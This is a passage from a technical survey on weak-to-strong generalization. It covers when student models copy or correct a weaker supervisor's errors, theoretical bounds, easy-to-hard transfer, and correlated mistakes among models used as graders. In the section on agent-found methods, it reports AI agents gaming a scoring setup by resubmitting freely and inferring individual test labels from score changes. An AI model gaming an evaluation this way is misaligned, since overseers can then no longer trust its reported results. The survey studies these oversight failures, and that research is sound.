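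This result can occur even if the student hides nothing. A confident supervisor gives a label close to 1, which keeps the student's answer far from the threshold of 0.5. An unsure supervisor might give 0.6, and then a small push from the second goal can change the answer. A more capable student also knows more things that its supervisor doesn't, so this category contains more items. Whatever the cause, these mistakes are a problem for oversight because they occur where the supervisor is least able to notice them. The experiment measures where the new mistakes occur, not whether the student copied them, and the supervisor's own label for such an item may be correct.

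### Methods found by AI agents

Wen and colleagues describe AI agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods on a dataset of chat preferences, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

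One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, explicitly estimates how often the supervisor is wrong under different conditions, such as when it lacks confidence or when the untrained student disagrees with it. The method then uses Bayes' rule to combine each label with the student's judgment, trains the student on the result, and repeats the process with the improved student. It discounts the supervisor's mistakes using the same kind of knowledge that a human simulator would use to reproduce them.

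Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representation of the data. It favors labels that a simple classifier can predict from that representation and that match the labels of similar items. This should remove isolated mistakes. But a supervisor that is always wrong about one type of item gives those items matching, predictable labels, so the method could keep the errors a student is most likely to learn.

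The search scored methods only by PGR, so it can't show whether that happened. The 0.97 is also probably too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some kept whichever of many random starting points scored best. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one answer and watching the score. The researchers tried two methods on new data, and one worked on both math and coding problems while the other worked only on math. The method that models the supervisor's mistakes improved the score by half a point, within the noise, when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

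## Which errors are copied: predictable and unpredictable mistakes

A student can repeat its supervisor's mistakes on new questions only if it can predict them, so two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 2,000 wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 80% of the labels are right for every kind of question, and a student that learns the usual label for each kind will answer nearly all of them correctly. If the mistakes fall on the 2,000 longest questions, a student can match every label by learning the correct answer and reversing it when the question is long, but it will then be only 80% accurate.

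A student that models its supervisor perfectly repeats mistakes only on the kinds of question that the supervisor gets wrong more than half the time. If the supervisor gets 40% of long questions wrong, the student assigns a 60% probability to the correct answer on each one, so its yes-or-no answer is still right.

### Linear probes on science questions

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues changed the pattern of mistakes while keeping the accuracy of the labels the same. They began with linear probes so that the student could copy its supervisor exactly. They recorded the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor probe used only some of these activations. The student probe used the same ones and others, which it could ignore by giving them a weight of zero. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 correctly labeled items and then labeled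 another 13,000 for the students.

The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, but not always. Burns and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the new labels were as accurate as the supervisor's had been. Students trained on the new labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

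A third version combined the two kinds of mistake. The researchers took a supervisor that used 300 activations, flipped some of its labels at random, and trained a student that could use all the activations. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it copied the systematic mistakes but not the random ones.

Li and Cai give a theoretical example of the same effect. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it cannot represent the supervisors' largest error. In the SciQ experiment, the student could represent all of the supervisor's errors.

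### Six sets of equally accurate labels

Burns and colleagues then went back to finetuning whole language models. For each dataset, they compared a small model's labels with five artificial sets of labels. They made each set by flipping correct labels until its error rate matched the small model's.

| Labels | Items with wrong labels | What would predict a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Those the small model gets wrong | The small model's weaknesses |
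| Random | A random selection | Nothing |
| Longest prompts | The longest items | Length |
| Shortest prompts | The shortest items | Length |
| Ceiling model unsure | Those on which the ceiling model is least confident | The student's own uncertainty |
| Ceiling model sure | Those the ceiling model gets right most confidently | The student's own confidence |

The students' performance varied widely, even though every set was equally accurate. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training. Students learned the mistakes on the longest prompts much faster than the small model's mistakes, presumably because length is easy to detect. Stopping early therefore works less well against simple patterns, since the student may learn the mistakes about as quickly as the task.

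Copying lowers the student's accuracy more in one of the last two patterns than in the other. The loss is larger when the wrong labels are on the items the student knows best, because nearly every copied mistake replaces a correct answer. It is smaller when they are on items the student is unsure about, since it would have missed some of those anyway.

Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose mistakes that students will correct, such as random ones, but that these are a poor substitute for human errors. A method may perform well on randomly corrupted labels only because it averages out noise. In their main experiments, several standard remedies for noisy labels did little. Generalized cross-entropy, which penalizes disagreement with a label less harshly than the ordinary loss, performed no better. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when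 about 60% of all its labels were right, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

The most extreme test made the supervisor's mistakes completely predictable. Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in a form such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match the labels just by repeating the verdict.

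| Training | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

This is the clearest evidence that predictability matters. The supervisor made the same mistakes as before, and the student started with the same knowledge. The only change was how easily the student could predict the label, and that removed almost all of the improvement.

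The confidence loss, which rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It probably failed because of its timing. If the student learns to repeat the verdict before the loss has much weight, the loss then makes it more confident in the copied answers.

The setup is artificial, because a rater's verdict would not normally appear in the question. But it shows that whether a mistake is predictable depends on the information the student is given. If a rater makes more mistakes late in the day, those mistakes look random to a student given only the questions. A timestamp would make them partly predictable, and a rater's name could do the same for mistakes that rater tends to make. Removing such details from the training data should reduce copying, but the student could still learn mistakes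 that depend on the question itself.

### Human mistakes that follow from the question

Many human mistakes do depend on the question. A rater with too little time will make more mistakes on long items, which is similar to the pattern that students learned fastest. A reviewer who doesn't know about a type of security flaw will approve programs that contain it. People who share a misconception will give the same wrong answer whenever it comes up, and a model that has read widely may know both the misconception and the correction. This case resembles the last row of the table of planted patterns, in which the wrong labels are on the questions that the student answers correctly with the most confidence. Even misreading is partly predictable, because people misread long or badly written questions more often.

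Predictable mistakes matter most because collecting more labels doesn't remove them and only makes the supervisor's habits easier for the student to learn. Future models may learn human habits especially easily, and Burns and colleagues consider this a reason their results may be too optimistic.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied errors that are more like human mistakes. They argue that errors in complex text tend to be systematic because they arise from faulty reasoning or social biases. They trained models on demonstrations (complete written answers) instead of yes-or-no labels. In most of their experiments, a smaller model wrote the demonstrations for math problems, database queries and general instructions. The students did better than the smaller model on all three but learned some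 of its mistakes, and they did much worse than the same models trained on correct demonstrations.

A second stage of training did little to correct those mistakes. Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between pairs of answers, in this case made by the small model. The student learned the flaws in the comparisons when DPO let it change a lot, but a strong penalty for moving away from its starting point kept it from unlearning the mistakes it had learned from the demonstrations. DPO did improve the student when the comparisons were always correct.

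Ye and colleagues instead correct the training data. They split the demonstrations in half and train one model on each half. Each model then writes new answers for the half it has not seen, because on its own half it would be likely to repeat memorized mistakes. The supervisor compares each new answer with the old one and keeps whichever looks better. They change at most 15% of the answers in each round, then train a new model from scratch on the updated dataset. This method beat DPO on all three tasks. Replacing answers without the supervisor's comparison made the students worse.

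The method should work best on mistakes that are specific to individual demonstrations. If the supervisor makes the same mistake throughout the data, each model can learn it from its half of the data, and the new answers will contain it too. The supervisor may also prefer the wrong answer for the same reason it wrote one. Ye and colleagues point out that the data improves as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time, but a supervisor that does so overall can still usually pick the worse answer on a particular type of question.

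They repeated the experiment with people. Paid workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. A worker later replaced that answer with a model's correct one. In each of the two rounds, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time. Relabeling again did better than DPO.

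The results with people most resembled those of the model experiments with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons. The workers could apparently still recognize a better answer when they lacked the time to write one. A person who doesn't understand the subject may be unable to do either, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not reproduce mistakes caused by a lack of understanding. They used GPT-4o to judge the overall quality of the answers, so the human study doesn't show which of the workers' mistakes the students copied.

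Other work confirms that human mistakes in labels hurt training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a training method that uses no outside labels. On three tasks, the method matched finetuning on correct labels and beat finetuning on crowdworkers' labels. One of the tasks was TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because people often answer them with misconceptions.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, state that finetuning on erroneous human supervision can leave a model worse than before. They cite *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), which trains models to criticize flawed answers rather than imitate answers. Its models scored 4% to 10% higher than conventionally finetuned ones across six math benchmarks. But GPT-4o wrote the critiques, so some of the improvement may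 come from GPT-4o's knowledge.

### Mistakes that come from a misleading cue

Some predictable mistakes come from a spurious correlation, in which a cue usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In 95% of the original training images in the Waterbirds dataset, water birds appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. A supervisor that has learned to use the background will tend to get the other 5% wrong.

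Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this with five pretrained image models and four datasets. They varied the share of unusual images in both the correctly labeled data that trained the supervisor and the images that the supervisor then labeled for the student. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, the student improved more over the supervisor as the student's images became more balanced. But when the supervisor had trained on skewed data, the student improved most on images that were just as skewed, and improved less as they became more balanced.

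This is surprising because balanced data is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. A likely explanation is that a supervisor misled by the background mislabels the unusual images, so a balanced set contains more wrong labels, and those errors follow a pattern. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, the student's improvement tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares. With enough labels, the student always beats its supervisor if the shares are equal, but if they differ, it can fail to even with unlimited labels.

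Their remedy is to retrain the student on the images it is most confident about, using generalized cross-entropy. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor had trained on skewed data and the student's images were balanced, choosing confident images mattered more than the loss, contributing 4.8 percentage points on Waterbirds compared with 1.0. The selection tended to discard the unusual images, so much of the benefit may come from leaving out wrong labels rather than correcting them. Selecting by confidence works only if the student is less confident about the images its supervisor gets wrong, so it would not help with mistakes the student had already learned thoroughly.

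A student misled by a cue may still represent the right concept, as in Burns and colleagues' probe experiment. They also mention earlier research that found this in models whose answers were very biased.

### Whether capable models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to label data and grade answers. If the supervisor and student already make the same mistakes, the student doesn't have to learn them from the labels, because the labels match the answers it would have given anyway.

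Measuring this similarity requires a correction for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity score is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a refined version of this score that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' probabilities.

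The study compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so its finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes doesn't come from companies building new models out of their own older ones. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate was also higher for more accurate models, and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. Part of the trend may be harmless, because some wrong options are closer to the truth and better models may be more likely to choose them.

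This need not conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students repeat fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes. They held the supervisor fixed while the student grew, which widened the gap between the two. If AI supervisors improve along with their students, the gap may stay small and their mistakes may become more alike.

Similarity also affects grading. In *Great Models Think Alike*, nine models judged the answers of 39 others, and each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

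Choosing a supervisor from another model family may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

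Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Both then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this rate to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments with one type of linear probe and found that ρ fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. The rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose slightly. Across all pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

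Probes made fewer shared mistakes than the models' text answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as if both were right. A supervisor with a consistent misconception makes the second kind of mistake. To find such cases, the researchers trained a classifier on the models' activations, using claims with known answers. Its AUROC for identifying the false claims among those both models accepted was 0.82 on familiar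 datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

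## When theory says a student will correct its teacher

A student lowers its training loss by copying its teacher's mistakes, so any theory in which the student corrects them must include something that prevents exact copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds three candidates in earlier work: the student can represent things the teacher can't, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops early. The theories differ in how long this obstacle to copying lasts as students get larger and the number of labels grows.

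### Mistakes the student cannot express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider models that predict a number, such as how well a chemical dissolves. Let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between the predictions of a and b. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. This is true if finetuning changes only a model's last linear layer.
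- The set includes the truth.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher.

It follows that

d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

The last term is called the misfit. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The proof is short. Let f be the truth, w the teacher and s the student, and let E denote an average over inputs. Now take a function a fraction t of the way from the student to the truth, s + t(f − s). The student could have learned it, because the set is convex. Its distance from the teacher is

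d(s, w) + 2t E[(f − s)(s − w)] + t² d(s, f)

The student is already as close to the teacher as it can get, so this is at least d(s, w) for every t between 0 and 1. For very small t the last term is negligible, so E[(f − s)(s − w)] can't be negative. The teacher's error is

d(w, f) = d(s, f) + d(s, w) + 2E[(f − s)(s − w)]

Dropping the last term, which is zero or positive, leaves the theorem.

If the set also includes the teacher, the closest function to the teacher is the teacher itself, so the misfit is zero and the student has the same error of 0.30. The human simulator is an example of this case, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will improve on its teacher.

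The assumption that the student can express the truth matters as well. Li and Cai give an exact formula for a student that learns the function in a linear space closest to its teacher. The student's error is the part of the teacher's error that the student can express, plus the error the student would have after training on correct labels. In the example, the student can express 0.18 of the teacher's error, so its total error is 0.23 if its error with correct labels would be 0.05. If its error with correct labels would instead be 0.15, the total is 0.33, and the student is worse than its teacher.

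Disagreement with a teacher therefore doesn't prove that the student has corrected it. Li and Cai describe two possible worlds in which the teacher's predictions are the same, the student's predictions are the same, and the misfit between teacher and student is 1. The student's error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one world and 1 higher in the other, and nobody could tell from unlabeled data, however much they had, which world is real.

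Charikar and colleagues found that the student's improvement closely matched the misfit on artificial data. They also trained eight students to predict a property of molecules, each using labels from a different weak teacher. The student with the lowest teacher error minus misfit was the most accurate. However, its error was 1.07, above the predicted maximum of 0.90, and the other seven students also exceeded theirs. A second version of the theorem allows for this by adding error terms for students that can't express the truth exactly and are trained on a limited number of labels.

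The theorem seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes. A larger student can express more functions, so it should match its teacher more closely. Charikar and colleagues answer that a model's strength depends on how well it represents the data, not on how many functions it can express. In one experiment with little pretraining data, an eight-layer network learned a worse representation than a two-layer one. When the two-layer network taught the eight-layer one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost.

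A better representation could make the truth easy to express with a linear layer and the teacher's mistakes hard to express. That would explain the trend, but Burns and colleagues mostly finetuned whole models. The functions such a model can learn don't form a convex set, and they may include a close copy of a much smaller teacher. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by averaging k student models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

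### Correct labels on similar inputs

A student may also be unable to copy a mistake without getting similar questions wrong. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give each input x a neighborhood N(x) of similar inputs, such as paraphrases of a movie review. If a student gives neighbors the same answer, and a mislabeled review has correctly labeled neighbors, the student can't fit all the labels. If it copies the mistake, it gets those neighbors wrong.

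This works only if correct and incorrect labels are sufficiently mixed, a condition called expansion. Let B be the correctly labeled inputs of one true class and A the mislabeled ones. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B has

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B)

With c = 0.8, for any half of the correctly labeled inputs, more than 40% of the mislabeled inputs must neighbor at least one input in that half. The theorem requires this only for sets of inputs that some possible student answers correctly and consistently.

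Suppose the teacher mislabels a share α of a class, and the student gives at least one neighbor a different answer on a share ρ of it. If the student is consistent and close enough to the teacher for the theorem to apply, then

student error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

If a teacher is wrong 20% of the time and a perfectly consistent student disagrees with it on 15% of inputs, an expansion parameter of c = 0.8 limits the student's error to 11%. Without expansion, the student's error could be as high as 35%, the sum of the two rates.

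The researchers tested this on movie reviews. Their teacher was a simple rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly, but their student, a linear classifier on a pretrained language model's representation of each review, could not fit the labels exactly. They used language models to write the paraphrases used as neighbors. The student errors below are the highest from five training runs.

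| True class | Teacher's error | Measured c | Predicted maximum student error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected its teacher on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but not on positive ones. It also did better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

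Correct neighbors can come from inputs that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one, according to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). The teacher uses the easy pattern to label these inputs correctly, and the student learns the hard pattern from them.

Expansion may also explain why students quickly learned the planted mistakes on long prompts. Paraphrases of a long prompt are usually long too, so most of a long prompt's neighbors also have wrong labels. A person who misjudges a whole category of cases creates the same problem.

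On this account, larger students should copy fewer of their teacher's errors if they group inputs by meaning, because a mislabeled question then sits closer to correctly labeled ones. But a larger model can also make finer distinctions, and if it separates the mislabeled questions from their neighbors, it can copy the mistakes. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is stronger. Burns and colleagues list consistency as a property that researchers could measure without knowing the true answers, and the theorem gives a reason to measure it.

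### Fitting every label without becoming the teacher

A student may not learn to imitate its teacher even when it can represent the teacher exactly. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) prove this for linear classifiers with far more features than training examples. The teacher trains on so few correct labels that it does barely better than guessing. It then labels a larger set of inputs, and the student fits all of those labels using the smallest possible weights.

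The student's accuracy depends on λ, the ratio of true signal to noise in its scores on new inputs:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

A ratio λ of 1 gives 75% accuracy, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. Wu and Sahai prove that with too few labels from the teacher, λ shrinks toward zero as the problem grows, and the student ends up guessing at random. Above a threshold number of labels, λ grows without limit and accuracy approaches 100%. In some cases the student succeeds even though it would have failed if trained on the few correct labels the teacher had.

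This is an example of benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong labels without doing much worse on new data. The feature that determines the right answer is more prominent in the student's representation than in the teacher's, so the faint signal in the labels adds up to enough for the student to learn that feature. The student fits the mistakes through tiny adjustments to many other features, and together these adjustments have little effect on new inputs.

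*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a small worked example in which the teacher's error is about 0.4 and the student fits the teacher's labels almost perfectly, yet the student's error on new data is only about 0.16. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with a teacher that identifies car brands by the cars' overall design and a student that identifies them by their logos. The teacher's mistakes are almost unrelated to the features the student uses, so they act like random noise in the student's training, and their effect is inversely proportional to the number of labels.

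Here, a shortage of labels relative to features keeps the student from copying its teacher. Similarly, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* finds that a student with exactly its teacher's capacity and training rule can outperform it, because a limited number of labels prevents the student from reproducing the teacher.

This gives a simple explanation for why larger students copied less. If a larger student has more features, all else equal, a fixed number of labels does less to determine the teacher. The protection would weaken as labels accumulate, and Wu and Sahai expect imitation once labels greatly outnumber features. They also expect, but don't prove, a third phase in which a student with many features imitates its teacher anyway. This could happen when the features behind the teacher's mistakes are moderately prominent to the student, as familiar human misconceptions might be.

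### Learning the truth before the mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can correct its teacher without being a pretrained model like GPT-4. Both models are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training changes only the second. The student has many more units than the teacher. Its training must stop early in this setting, because a student that trains to the end mimics its teacher.

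*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the error of an infinitely wide student at every point in training. The labels are a sum of patterns, and by time t the student has learned a share 1 − exp(−ψt) of each, where ψ is larger for simpler patterns. At t = 3, it has learned 95% of a pattern with ψ = 1 and 3% of one with ψ = 0.01. By t = 500, it has learned 99% of the second pattern too. If the truth consists of simple patterns and the teacher's mistakes mostly of complex ones, training should therefore stop around t = 3.

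Even with early stopping, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the student's can be no lower than 0.09. Some students reach this limit, but when the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, the best time to stop for one pattern can be wrong for another. The formulas only approximate real networks, though they closely match the simulations.

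This theory explains why accuracy on the preference data rose and then fell as students trained, and it fits the finding that early stopping helps less against simple mistakes. It doesn't explain the trend with student size, because it assumes every student is infinitely wide.

Networks that learn their own features behave similarly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses artificial data in which each input contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both. The teacher can learn only the easy signal and guesses when it is absent, so its accuracy is 85%. A student trained on 75 of the teacher's labels memorized them and did no better than the teacher, while one trained on 2,000 labels surpassed it. With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect early in training, then became less accurate as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes.

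The same pattern appeared in altered images of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The results varied between runs by about as much as these differences, so they only suggest a trend.

Other results concern what a student inherits from its teacher. In linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student copies its teacher's errors on the patterns it has learned and filters out much of the rest. But the teacher's labels lack the patterns the teacher can't represent, which limits how well the student can do. In classification, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also identifies the teacher as a main limit, along with the training objective, and warns that a student trained for too long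 overfits the teacher's labels.

A pretrained student may already know what the labels leave out. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a reward model whose pretraining has narrowed each task to a small set of possible features. They prove that the teacher's labels let the student find the right feature quickly, because the number of examples it needs depends on the size of this set rather than on the full input. The student also keeps what it knows about other tasks. However, the teacher's error limits the guaranteed accuracy of the learned feature, so the theorem explains how weak labels draw out existing knowledge better than how a student corrects mistakes. For the same reason, it doesn't predict that larger students will copy less.

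### Very strong students with very weak teachers

A Bayesian analysis posted on the Alignment Forum in November 2025 examines what happens as the gap between student and teacher keeps growing. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its belief toward those that best predict the data. If one of a strong student's hypotheses describes how the weak teacher labels, the student should learn to imitate the teacher once it has seen enough labels.

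According to the analysis, this may not happen at first. Suppose a teacher gives good answers 90% of the time and bad ones otherwise. A student might have one hypothesis for good behavior and another for bad, but none for the mixture. If each hypothesis allows for 1% exceptions, encoding 100 of the teacher's answers takes about 68 bits under the good hypothesis and 598 under the bad one. The student therefore settles on good behavior and is more reliable than its teacher. But a student that also has the hypothesis "good 90% of the time" needs only 47 bits. By the earlier calculation in bits, it will eventually switch to that hypothesis unless it initially gave it zero probability.

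A student can have more hypotheses than its teacher and still lack the one that copies the teacher, errors included. The analysis compares imitation to running an old video game on a modern computer, which has to be much more powerful than the original console. A student may likewise have to be far stronger than its teacher to copy it faithfully. The analysis concludes that as the gap in strength grows, the student should eventually learn the teacher's errors instead of correcting them, at least if there are enough labels.

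Burns and colleagues saw no such reversal, even across the very wide range of model sizes they tested. Their result shows that a wide gap alone isn't enough to produce imitation, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because the labels were limited and the analysis gives no threshold for how large the gap must be. According to the analysis, pretraining also matters. A student that has already read many of its teacher's outputs would imitate the teacher more easily, and it may have nothing better than human behavior to draw on when a task calls for superhuman performance.

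The proposed remedy is to treat each label as weak evidence. An ordinary Bayesian update makes the student certain that the label is right. A softer update might only double the odds, which raises a probability of 2/3 to 4/5. If the labels keep coming, softer updates only delay imitation, so each new label must also count for enough less than the last that the teacher's total influence stays finite. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, an endless supply of labels would count as only two. The proposal leaves open how to measure a label's influence on a neural network, and its author doesn't expect it to make superhuman performance any more likely.

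## Training only on cases the supervisor gets right

A student can't learn its supervisor's mistakes from training data that contains none. Developers could therefore train a reporter only on questions that people answer reliably, then ask it questions that people can't answer. Christiano and colleagues analyze this strategy first because it is the obvious one to try. It needs no new training method, and every label in the data matches the direct translator's answer.

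The strategy can still fail. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that error-free answers give a model no reason to prefer the truth to whatever the questioner believes. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject the proposal because it could fail in this way. The possibility of failure doesn't show how often real training produces a model that simulates the questioner.

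To tell whether a student has learned to give true answers or to imitate its supervisor, an experimenter needs both the true answers to the test questions and the supervisor's wrong ones. Mallen and colleagues have both, but most experiments on easy-to-hard generalization (training on easy items and testing on harder ones) have only the true answers. When a student fails a hard question in such an experiment, it may be imitating a confused person, or it may not know the answer. Success is also ambiguous, because experts wrote the answer keys and a student can get full marks by predicting what experts would say.

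### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four public datasets: grade-school science, high school and college science and math, trivia that requires combining several facts, and math word problems. They sorted the questions by six human measures of difficulty, such as grade level, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. For each measure, they trained a model on either easy or hard questions and tested it on hard ones. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, an open model.

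They report the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (score after easy training − score with no training) / (score after hard training − score with no training)

SGR, like Uzunoğlu and colleagues' measure, counts gains over the student's untrained score. If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, its SGR is 80%, because the easy questions raised its score by 8 points and the hard ones by 10.

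In the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. SGR was between 70% and 100% for all six measures, and on the two science datasets easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Finetuning on 160 questions gave similar results on three of the four datasets but weaker transfer on the math word problems. Hase and colleagues also trained linear probes on the model's activations. SGR on the high school and college questions stayed near 100% for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

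Transfer weakened when the gap in difficulty was very large. On college questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

Easy questions can be better training data than hard ones if people label them more accurately. Hase and colleagues mislabeled some of the training questions, always giving the hard ones twice the error rate of the easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, a probe trained on the easy questions did better on hard test questions than one trained on the hard questions.

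Ten grade-school examples can't teach a model college physics, so the knowledge must come from pretraining. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out this knowledge largely regardless of their difficulty, perhaps because they lead the model to answer from an internal representation of what is true. To check whether the examples only taught the answer format, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format and found that the difficulty of the examples did affect the score.

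These results are good evidence that labels on easy questions can bring out a model's knowledge about harder ones. They are much weaker evidence that the model learned to be a translator rather than a simulator, because the dataset doesn't include the mistakes an unqualified labeler would make. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only on questions people had already labeled reliably, and that the model may have seen some of the answers in pretraining.

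### Chess puzzles and other measures of difficulty

Burns and colleagues ran their own easy-to-hard experiments because doing well on easy items and badly on hard ones is a natural kind of systematic error for a supervisor. They used correct labels so that only the difficulty of the training items varied.

Their chess puzzles have Elo ratings, which measure how hard human players find them. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, usually 50,000 of them, and tested the models on all puzzles and on those rated 2000 or more. The trained models beat the untrained ones across all puzzles, but did no better or slightly worse on the hard ones.

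The improvement extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. It may have stopped there because the models were already good before finetuning. They had been pretrained only on games by players rated 1800 or higher, and finetuning on easy puzzles may have replaced some of what they learned from those games. The result shows a failure to transfer, but it isn't evidence of a human simulator. To test for one, we would need to know whether the models' wrong moves on hard puzzles were the moves a weaker player would choose.

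The language tasks have no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues made two kinds. The first rates a question by the smallest model that answers it correctly along with every larger model. If only the second-smallest of four models gets a question wrong, the question gets the third-smallest model's rating. For a fixed number of training examples, including harder questions generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well after training only on easy ones. Small models' accuracy fell again once the questions became too hard for them to fit.

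For the second rating, GPT-4 picked the easier question in each of a set of pairs. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions by this rating generalized very well in preliminary tests. However, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, even though the extra context can make them easier for a model. If the ratings are noisy, some of the training questions rated easy are actually hard, which makes the transfer look better than it is.

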